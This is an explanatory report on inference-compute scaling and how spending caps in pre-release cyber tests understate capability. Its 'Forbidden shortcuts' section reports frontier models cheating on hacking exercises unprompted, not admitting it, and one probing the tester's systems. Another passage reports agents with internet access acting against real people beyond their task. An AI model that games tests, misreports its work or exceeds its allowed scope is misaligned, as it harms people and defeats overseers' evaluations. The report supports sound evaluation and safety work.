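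The gains are also limited by what the model knows, because it can't work out an obscure fact by thinking longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that on tasks that depend mainly on knowledge, longer reasoning did not improve results and sometimes made them worse. This limit applies to reasoning without tools, since an agent with a search engine could look the fact up.

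### When the test causes the plateau

A flat curve can also reflect the rules of the test. In the runs without feedback, models used the full budget in 34.5% of TerminalBench runs, fewer than 8% of runs on any other benchmark, and none on HealthBench. Nearly all the runs that stopped short of the budget ended because the judge decided that the model was repeating itself. On HealthBench, models left most of the 10 million tokens unused, so the flat curve shows that they stopped producing new answers under this protocol. It doesn't show whether using the full budget would have improved their scores.

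On Humanity's Last Exam, most models' single-run scores had levelled off by 5 million tokens, but splitting the same budget across ten fresh attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. A user would still need a way to recognise the right answer among the ten.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a 2026 post on the Substack blog joelbkr, METR staff report that a single attempt by an AI agent typically reaches a plateau on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. METR researchers expected repeated attempts to level off too, but the scores kept rising. Because many RE-Bench tasks show agents their current score, a scaffold could run short attempts one after another inside a single long run and keep the best result. This would remove the plateau without changing the model. The post also describes PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten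 hours to improve a small model. Some agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to do better.

In some cases, neither a larger token budget nor a more elaborate scaffold helped. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes an attempt to raise the horizons of two models by running them in their developers' own programming tools, which have far more elaborate instructions than METR's general scaffolds. Neither tool produced a significant improvement. Claude Opus 4.5's score was still rising when the model reached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, but the preliminary estimate of its horizon barely changed.

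AISI cites METR's results, which agree with the small gain on SWE-Bench Pro, as a sign that growth at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks. But METR also saw Opus 4.5 tick off the steps of a plan, judge its solution poor at the last step, and submit it anyway. METR thinks instructions not to give up early could help moderately. A model that stops too soon won't benefit from a higher budget until somebody changes the scaffold.

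*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a way to reconcile rising curves with plateaus. Redwood expects that the compute a model needs at first grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's working hours do. Past some length, returns level off, and this happens later for more capable models. Where answers are easy to check, there may be a long stretch before the plateau with poorer but still useful returns, in which eight times the compute doubles the length of task the model can do. This is a hypothesis, which Redwood illustrates with invented data, but it predicts what AISI saw on FrontierMath, where older models flattened first. It also implies that a model's scores can flatten on a benchmark of short tasks while larger budgets still improve its performance on long ones.

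### When longer reasoning lowers the score

A model can do worse when it reasons for longer, as the experiment by Zhou and colleagues showed. AISI's curves can't show this, because *S(t)* keeps the best score of each run and so never falls. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks specifically to find such cases.

In the simplest task, the prompt contains the statement that you have an apple and an orange, up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and a question about how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the distractions were pieces of Python code. In its written reasoning, the model would consider the simple answer and then return to the distractions,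 apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked the model to reason more or less, and they separately collected five responses to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. The most dramatic result came from the ranking, where DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. The drop didn't appear when the researchers asked for longer reasoning, so the extra length may not have caused the errors, and the model may instead write more when it is confused.

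Results on other tasks were mixed. When models had to predict grades from several pieces of information, longer reasoning led some to rely on plausible but irrelevant details. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. On logic puzzles, longer responses were less accurate for most models, but asking for more reasoning improved some models' scores. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy.

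Failures caused by longer reasoning don't lower a model's effective capability, because users can choose shorter reasoning. But a developer who runs every test at maximum effort, assuming this gives the highest score, will occasionally understate what the model can do.

### Can inference stand in for training?

If extra inference compute helps enough, a model might match one trained with far more compute. Ord (2025) suggests in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a model trained with 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the individual calculations that chips perform) might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. It would then match models trained with a thousand times as much compute, including some that lawmakers regulate because of their training compute.

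Nobody could afford 10,000 times the compute on every request, and Ord expects the danger to appear first on a few important tasks. Somebody who wants help with a weapon needs good answers to a small number of questions and might use 100,000 times the normal compute on each. Ord also accepts that current techniques often hit plateaus, and that the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute. As evidence that plateaus are receding, Ord points to OpenAI's o3, which made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that any one model can make use of 10,000 times its normal compute.

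*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the idea by combining published scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The work came out of a fellowship at MIRI, a nonprofit whose governance team has proposed an international agreement with limits on training compute. The main analysis groups the results by training compute and tokens used, then averages the ten best scores in each group. It covers four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents.

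Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Returns from extra tokens diminished in every release period, although the number of tokens models could use before their scores flattened generally grew. Making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute took about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). Ruiloba Portilla thinks the last two findings slightly undermine Ord's example, but that anyone setting limits on training compute should still allow for the jump in capability that extra inference could bring.

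Forethought and Ruiloba Portilla agree on how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. Forethought's rule of thumb values an order of magnitude of inference at 0.7 orders of magnitude of training. Matching one order of magnitude of training therefore takes 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude of inference, which is the figure Ruiloba Portilla reports. Both also cite an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI.

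Ruiloba Portilla's own numbers imply a lower price. The 1.4 comes from the tokens that models in two training bands needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, which were 1.6 million for the 10²⁴ band and 111,300 for the 10²⁵ band. The ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the rate held across the whole range, Ord's example would require the following:

| Basis | Inference needed to replace a tenfold cut in training | Inference needed to raise 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ |
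|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 14 times | about 3,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 25 times | about 16,000 times |
| Forethought's formula | 27 times | about 19,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson's range | 10–100 times | 1,000 to 1 million times |

Ord's 10,000 is well within these estimates. Token counts may also overstate how much inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and needs less computation per token. If developers split training compute evenly between a larger network and more data, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the weights. Generating fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that token counts are an imprecise measure for this reason.

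The disagreement is therefore about how far a user can go before a plateau makes the exchange rate useless.

### Does the reply settle it?

Ruiloba Portilla's trend lines can't show where a single model stops improving, because each point averages a different set of models. Suppose an efficient model scores 90% with 10,000 tokens and nobody runs it with more. A weaker model scores 60% with 10,000 tokens and 80% with 100,000. A line through the best score at each budget would fall from 90% to 80%, even though the only model tested at both budgets gained 20 points.

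Pooling also complicates the finding that models trained with more compute lead at every inference budget. These models tend to be newer, so some of their lead may come from better data and post-training. The training compute figures for most closed models are also estimates.

Most of the questions are short, and the runs used few tokens. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark, so 1.6 million tokens on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 8,000 per question, while AISI allowed at least 5 million per task. Scores on exams like GPQA and AIME can't exceed 100%, so the best models' curves must flatten near that limit. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, although they are one of the main ways to use a very large budget.

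On Humanity's Last Exam, one of Ruiloba Portilla's four benchmarks, AISI found that models gained another 12 points on average between 64,000 and 5 million tokens per question. On TerminalBench, every model was still improving at 10 million tokens. These curves do show diminishing returns. On hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each further point took more compute than the last. But scores can keep rising this way for a long time if the user can afford the compute.

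Ruiloba Portilla's claim about the importance of training is better supported. The older models AISI tested tended to plateau earlier on FrontierMath and solved fewer tasks at any budget. Some very weak models also gain little from extra compute, as Gemma-2B did on competitive programming even with 10,000 attempts per problem. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations seems unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁷ across all tasks. Ord's example is much more plausible for a single task where the weaker model occasionally succeeds and the user can recognise success.

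The cleanest evidence in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis comes from two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher at every budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more.

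That comparison covers only the models' built-in effort settings, so its budgets are far smaller than those in Ord's example. Both models' weights are public, so anyone could run them on TerminalBench with 10 million tokens per task to see whether the smaller model matches the larger one's performance on a normal budget.

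## What spending caps in pre-release tests hide

Testers have to stop each run somewhere, usually after a fixed number of tokens, turns or dollars. If a model's capability is still rising at that point, the score leaves out what users can achieve by spending more. The best evidence on how much it leaves out comes from cybersecurity, where AISI has run the same hacking exercises with small and very large budgets. In most of these exercises, the model has to find a flag, a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, so testers can easily tell whether it succeeded.

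### Censoring

Statisticians call an observation censored if they know only that an event had not happened by the time they stopped watching. A patient who is alive at the end of a five-year trial has survived at least five years, and recording a death on the last day would be a mistake. Testers make a similar mistake if they treat a run that hit its spending cap as proof that the model couldn't do the task.

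Let *T* be the number of tokens at which a run would succeed if it could continue, with *T* infinite for a run that would never succeed. A test with cap *B* measures *P(T ≤ B)*. A user who allows a larger budget, *B′*, gets:

*P(T ≤ B′) = P(T ≤ B) + P(B < T ≤ B′)*

The last term is the chance that a run would succeed after the cap. The test can't detect these late successes because it counts both runs that would never succeed and runs that only needed more tokens as failures.

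A cap also affects long tasks the most, because tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens. Suppose a model never makes a fatal mistake and needs 1.5 million tokens for each hour of skilled human work. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it would solve every task of up to an hour and 40 minutes and fail everything longer. With a cap of 50 million, it would solve tasks of up to about 33 hours. A test with the smaller cap would make the model seem to lack the skill for long tasks that it could finish with more tokens.

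AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers six exercises that take human experts eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

Claude Mythos Preview solved all six exercises every time within the cap, so it needed at most about 300,000 tokens per human hour, a fifth of the rate in the example. Human time is only a rough guide to which tasks a cap will cut off, and a cap may not hide any capability on a long task that the model can do efficiently.

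### Exercises that models solved only on large budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published a joint study of larger budgets. Each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on part of its private collection of hacking exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method.

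The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. About 8% of AISI's exercises went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six of the 71 exercises in the version of the collection that McFadyen and colleagues later analysed. All ten models in that analysis were still improving at 50 million tokens.

In AISI's hypothetical example of how this could affect a safety decision, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, as AISI roughly observed, the gain is about five points per doubling. A tester with a cap of 10 million tokens would then report a success rate of 17% or 18%.

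AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely. This particularly affects the 8% figure. If a model rarely solves an exercise, its only success might come late in a run by chance, and more runs might have included an earlier success. Some of the six or so exercises solved only late could therefore be solvable on a smaller budget, though not reliably.

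### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Separate exercises test one skill at a time. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. No model in AISI's tests completed this 20-hour attack on fewer than 30 million tokens.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per run. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 and never finished. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attack by either model.

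A cap hides less when a test counts completed steps. Opus 4.6 got halfway, but a pass-or-fail test would have scored it zero, the same as a model that couldn't take the first step. Counting steps also shows whether a model was still making progress when its budget ran out. Mythos Preview was, and AISI expected it to do better with more than 100 million tokens.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which no model had done before. Because the model itself had changed, these improvements don't show growth in a fixed model's capability. The rise from three to six successes in ten on The Last Ones could also be luck. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's average number of completed steps on that range levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a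 high level but short of the full number.

GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten runs. It was only the second model to do so, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and was due to make its weights available for anyone to download by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If the agencies had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing the success.

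AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes results on the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't deliberately plant a way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and had expected it to hold for much longer than it did, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Constantin gives these results:

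| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A cap of $168 would have cut off about half of the runs. If the fastest run was also the cheapest, a cap of $40 would have cut off all of them, and the model would have scored 0% instead of the 100% it scored with a sufficiently high cap. This is the most extreme example of censoring in the published results.

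GPT-5.6 Sol, however, has different weights from the two newer models, and nothing in these results suggests that it would have succeeded with a larger budget.

### How a cap changes the trend

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, using a success rate of 80%. Its earlier estimates capped each exercise at 2.5 million tokens. When it raised the cap to 50 million, the horizons grew considerably:

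| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

A token budget 20 times larger made the horizons six or seven times longer. If running out of tokens were the only obstacle, and tokens grew in proportion to human time, the horizons would have become 20 times longer. Models must also be failing long exercises for reasons that extra tokens don't fix, such as an early mistake that goes undetected.

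The cap also affected the estimated speed of progress. Across the past year's models, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Using the lower cap, AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or grew about sixfold per year. A trend 60% steeper would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold per year. This only illustrates the scale of the difference, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a somewhat different set of models. The trend is steeper under the higher cap because newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so a test that stops at 2.5 million misses more of what they can do.

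The 14-hour figure is uncertain. The longest exercise in AISI's collection takes 12 hours, so the estimate extends a fitted curve beyond the data. Only six exercises take eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. For nearly two-thirds of the collection, AISI uses expert estimates of how long an exercise takes instead of measured times. AISI had previously said that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

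The 2-hour figure is puzzling too, because Mythos Preview solved all the longest exercises within the lower cap. The figure probably comes from a trend line through several models, and the best model may be well above that line. The direction of the change is more certain than either number.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, produced separate estimates with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of about three hours with a budget of 2 million tokens. Here, a horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a lower standard than AISI's 80%. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the findings, rerunning the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with a budget of 10 million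 tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

That increase probably overstates the effect of the budget. Rerunning only the failures gives the model a second attempt as well as more tokens, and none of its successes can turn into failures. A model that solves each exercise half the time would reach 75% after one rerun of its failures with the same budget. A fairer test would rerun every exercise with 10 million tokens, or rerun the failures with 2 million and compare the results.

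Some comparisons between models don't depend much on the cap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model to the older closed model it most resembled. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI got the same matches with 2.5 million tokens per attempt as with 50 million. A low cap can therefore be enough to rank models even when it understates what all of them can do.

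### Why testers stop early and users can continue

AISI has good reasons for its caps. It keeps the 2.5-million limit to compare new models with older ones tested under the same limit. The cap also keeps success rates low enough to measure a time horizon. And testers have to run many exercises several times each for every model that matters.

Suppose a tester runs 71 exercises five times each. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run in the March study cost around $10, so the test would cost:

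*71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550*

A user who cares about only one target could spend the same $3,550 on 355 runs at it. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, the user would have a 97% chance of at least one success, while the tester's five runs at that target would probably all fail. To run every exercise 355 times, the tester would need 25,205 runs and about $252,000, and would have to spend that much again on the next model.

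For a government institute or a large AI company, $3,550 is not much money. AISI says that the cost of a single run is manageable and that the expense comes from the number of runs. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, for example, ran six models ten times each on 398 tasks, for a total of 23,880 runs. Even at $10 each, those runs would cost nearly $240,000. Testers could spend much more than usual on one important test, but they can't afford to do that for every test.

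Prices widen the gap, because the same number of tokens costs far less on some models than on others. AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run on its ranges at advertised prices:

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for $3,550 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | nearly 3,000 |

A cheap run is useful only if the model can do the task. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was already behind the frontier. Even 3,000 attempts may not help if V4-Pro gets stuck at the same step each time. But on exercises that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per exercise and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so someone with an easy enough target can repeat the attack very cheaply.

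Time also limits testers. Constantin reports that AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, ending on 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI launched the model. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, but they can't speed up a single long one. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy would have taken nearly half of those four days, leaving little time to study the result and try again with a better scaffold. Users can keep trying for as long as the model is available, which is indefinitely if they have downloaded the weights.

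Long runs of a capable hacking agent can also be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a test, beyond what their task allowed. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing. AISI had given agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, so restricting it makes tests safer but may make them less realistic.

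Testers have an important advantage over the public because they often work with a model whose safeguards are off, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. People who use the same models through OpenAI's service face those safeguards, and OpenAI can monitor and ban their accounts. The calculation with 355 runs therefore applies most directly to models with public weights, because nobody can monitor how people use a private copy or withdraw it. On AISI's evidence, such models reach the abilities of the best closed models four to seven months later.

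### Cost per success

A success rate says little about whether an attack is affordable. A model that succeeds 1% of the time may be a serious risk if each attempt costs a dollar, and a much smaller one if each costs $10,000. Irregular proposed a measure that combines the two:

*cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes*

The result depends on when each attempt stops. Imagine 100 runs at one difficult exercise, with tokens costing $1 per million. Two runs succeed at 10 million tokens, 28 more at 30 million, ten more at 50 million and two more at 100 million. The remaining 58 never succeed. Each run ends when it succeeds or reaches the cap:

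| Cap per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 0 | $500 | – |
| 10 million | 2 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 30 million | 30 | $2,960 | $99 |
| 50 million | 40 | $4,360 | $109 |
| 100 million | 42 | $7,360 | $175 |

Cost per success is very high at a low spending cap because most runs stop before they can finish. It falls as the cap rises and more runs succeed. Eventually it rises again, because most of the extra money goes to runs that have already made a fatal error or hit a problem the model can't solve. AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape for their own difficult exercises.

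AISI suggests that testers look for the lowest point on the curve to get a good estimate of capability without overspending. In the example, that point is at 30 million tokens, but 12 of the 42 runs that could succeed do so only after it. A tester who stops there therefore still underestimates the success rate of a single long run.

The lowest point better indicates what a user would do. Two runs of 30 million tokens cost at most $60 and have a 51% chance of at least one success, while one run of 100 million can cost $100 and succeeds only 42% of the time. A user who can recognise success would therefore do better to restart after 30 million tokens. But restarting before 10 million tokens achieves nothing in this example, and The Last Ones seems to be similar below 30 million.

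Cost per success can mislead when it averages over different exercises. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At $1 per million tokens, the short runs cost $40 per success and the long ones up to $167. But the short runs' successes may all come from easy exercises, and the $40 figure is irrelevant to someone interested in a hard exercise that no short run solves. Testers can avoid this problem by calculating cost per success separately for each exercise.

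### What the practice networks lack

The ranges that AISI used before Zero Energy were easier than most real targets. They had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use, and they didn't penalize a model for actions that would trigger an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

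Zero Energy addresses part of this objection. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, following many of the recommended practices for cyber defence, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

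Defenders matter especially for claims about large budgets, because a security team that noticed the model's first mistake could shut it out before it tried again. A capability curve measured on an undefended network may therefore rise for longer than it would on a defended one. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now probably need active defenders. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The added expense would leave testers with even less money for long runs.

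Another difference is that AISI's software told models whether they had completed an exercise. Real attackers don't get this signal, although it is often obvious whether an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback helped most on questions where models couldn't check their own answers, so it probably matters less for hacking than for exam questions. They had no hacking runs without feedback to test this.

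### Forbidden shortcuts

Some apparent successes could come from breaking the rules of the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking exercises without being told to. Cheating here means going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that runs the test.

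Models tried to cheat in 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures count only attempts that an automated monitor detected, so the real rates may be higher, though many attempts presumably failed. Still, cheating attempts are common enough to matter to the finding that models solve 8% of exercises only with large budgets. If some attempts worked, cheating could account for part of a late rise in a capability curve.

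Before publishing capability results, AISI has people read the records of its runs to check for cheating. To the best of AISI's knowledge, cheating hasn't inflated its reported scores, so it is unlikely to explain the main findings. But AISI warns that better models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect. Asking models whether they cheated doesn't help much, because they didn't reliably admit it.

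Larger budgets probably make the problem worse, though AISI hasn't reported how cheating varies with run length. A model that can't find the intended solution has more time to look for another. In one case, AISI had misconfigured an exercise, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Longer runs also produce longer records for people to check, which adds to the cost of raising a cap.

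Whether a shortcut should count depends on what the test is for. Copying a published solution or extracting the answer from the scoring software isn't evidence that the model could carry out a real attack, where neither exists. But a model that finds an unexpected way into the target network has shown an ability that an attacker could use, since attackers don't have to follow a tester's rules.

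## How company safety frameworks and laws treat inference budgets

AISI can choose its own inference budgets, but it doesn't decide whether a company releases a model. The developer usually decides this under a safety framework it wrote itself, which sets the risk thresholds and the safeguards required at each one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, mentions inference compute. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the hacking level, for example, if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

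### How much compute a test should use

Google says it will seek to test models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in order to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model", so the commitment extends to what users will build. But the framework doesn't specify a token budget, so a reader can't tell whether "appropriate" means 2 million tokens per attempt or 50 million.

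The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sounds stricter because it says testers should approximate the most that the relevant attacker could get out of the model, using the highest settings and best scaffolds available. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy told testers to consider the resources of a realistic attacker. Neither gave a figure for the inference budget. "Highest settings" also doesn't specify how much compute to test with, because a user who makes hundreds of attempts can use far more than a single attempt does at any setting.

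Some risk thresholds include a rough budget. Google's threshold for automating AI research requires a model to do a research team's work "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", so a system that needed a hundred times the team's budget wouldn't reach it. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help to "low to medium resourced actors", a phrase testers still have to convert into dollars. Almost any group that can equip a laboratory can afford a $1,000 run, which is at least a hundred times what most software benchmarks allow per task.

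Google DeepMind acknowledges that tests should be conservative because outsiders may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk". It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does. That assumption is fair for Google's own business but not for hacking or weapons, where a criminal group or a government may care about one task much more than a test team does.

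### Margins for later gains

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level.

This buffer is meant for progress from one model to the next, but users who get more out of already public weights also use it up. In AISI's tests, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened time horizons for hacking by about as much as a year of new models would, at the pace AISI had estimated under the lower cap. If a developer tested at the lower budget, a buffer sized for a few months of progress would be too small. A developer that tests at a high budget needs less margin, so it makes sense to set the buffer and the test budget together.

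Another provision lets Google consider "capability improvements after the risk assessment" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. But this step applies only to models that have reached a threshold. If Google finds that a model is below every threshold, it treats the risk as acceptable without further analysis. A later gain matters most for a model just under a threshold, because that model may have no special safeguards.

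Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a safety margin to allow for the limits of the company's tests and its assumptions about attackers. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level, it adds safeguards as though the model had.

Crossing an alert threshold has weaker consequences. Google may respond with safeguards, or it may move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Gemini models have been above the alert threshold for hacking since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that alert no longer gives early warning. Google has relied on additional tests and expert judgement instead.

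Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, aimed for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. By Forethought's rough conversion, that is equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in inference compute, somewhat less than the 20-fold difference between AISI's two caps.

### What triggers a new test

Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It runs another on a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google believes that the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risk. Google usually checks for such increases after a post-training run.

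A developer may not know when an outsider finds a better scaffold for its model, and a price cut can let users buy ten times as many tokens without any change to the weights. Google says it considers external evaluations and post-release monitoring "as appropriate", so news of a strong scaffold could lead to a review. It also promises periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, but its framework sets no date for retesting unchanged weights for hacking or weapons risks.

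Anthropic's policies have scheduled assessments by elapsed time. The 2023 version called for new tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and the 2024 version called for them once six months of such improvements had accumulated. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, provides for risk reports every three to six months. A time-based schedule suits gains made by users, because testing starts whether or not anyone has noticed the gains. It works only if testers use current scaffolds and inference budgets each time, since a new report based on old results would miss whatever the previous one missed.

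OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a new assessment when OpenAI changes how it deploys a model so much that the earlier one no longer applies, for example by publishing the weights or adding major features. The requirement covers changes that OpenAI makes, but not those its users make.

### Whether a high-effort mode is a new model

Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a glossary, which defines two versions as the same model when most of their underlying ability comes from a single "foundational training run". A high-effort mode that runs existing weights for longer is therefore the same model and doesn't automatically get a full assessment. Google could still treat the mode as a new version and check it for a material increase, but the framework doesn't make clear whether it must.

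Google published this version in April 2026, two months after a dispute over this question. It was the first update without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, even if the model inside them isn't new. That wording could include a high-effort mode, although OpenAI decides what counts as substantial. Either way, separate documents for variants of a model are practical. For example, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI's system card for one of its quick-answer models, has its own results for three sets of hacking tests, including a cyber range.

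### The Gemini Deep Think dispute

Google ran its full set of risk tests on its first widely available Deep Think system because of what it called "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, describes a system that explores several hypotheses in parallel before answering. The system scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, against 31.6%.

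In the review, Deep Think became the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google couldn't yet tell whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it released the system with added safeguards as a precaution. Further analysis later showed that the model had not reached that level. Google would have missed the alert if it had assumed that the results for 2.5 Pro also applied to Deep Think. But the two models differed in more than inference compute, because Google had also given Deep Think additional reinforcement learning and a collection of worked mathematics solutions.

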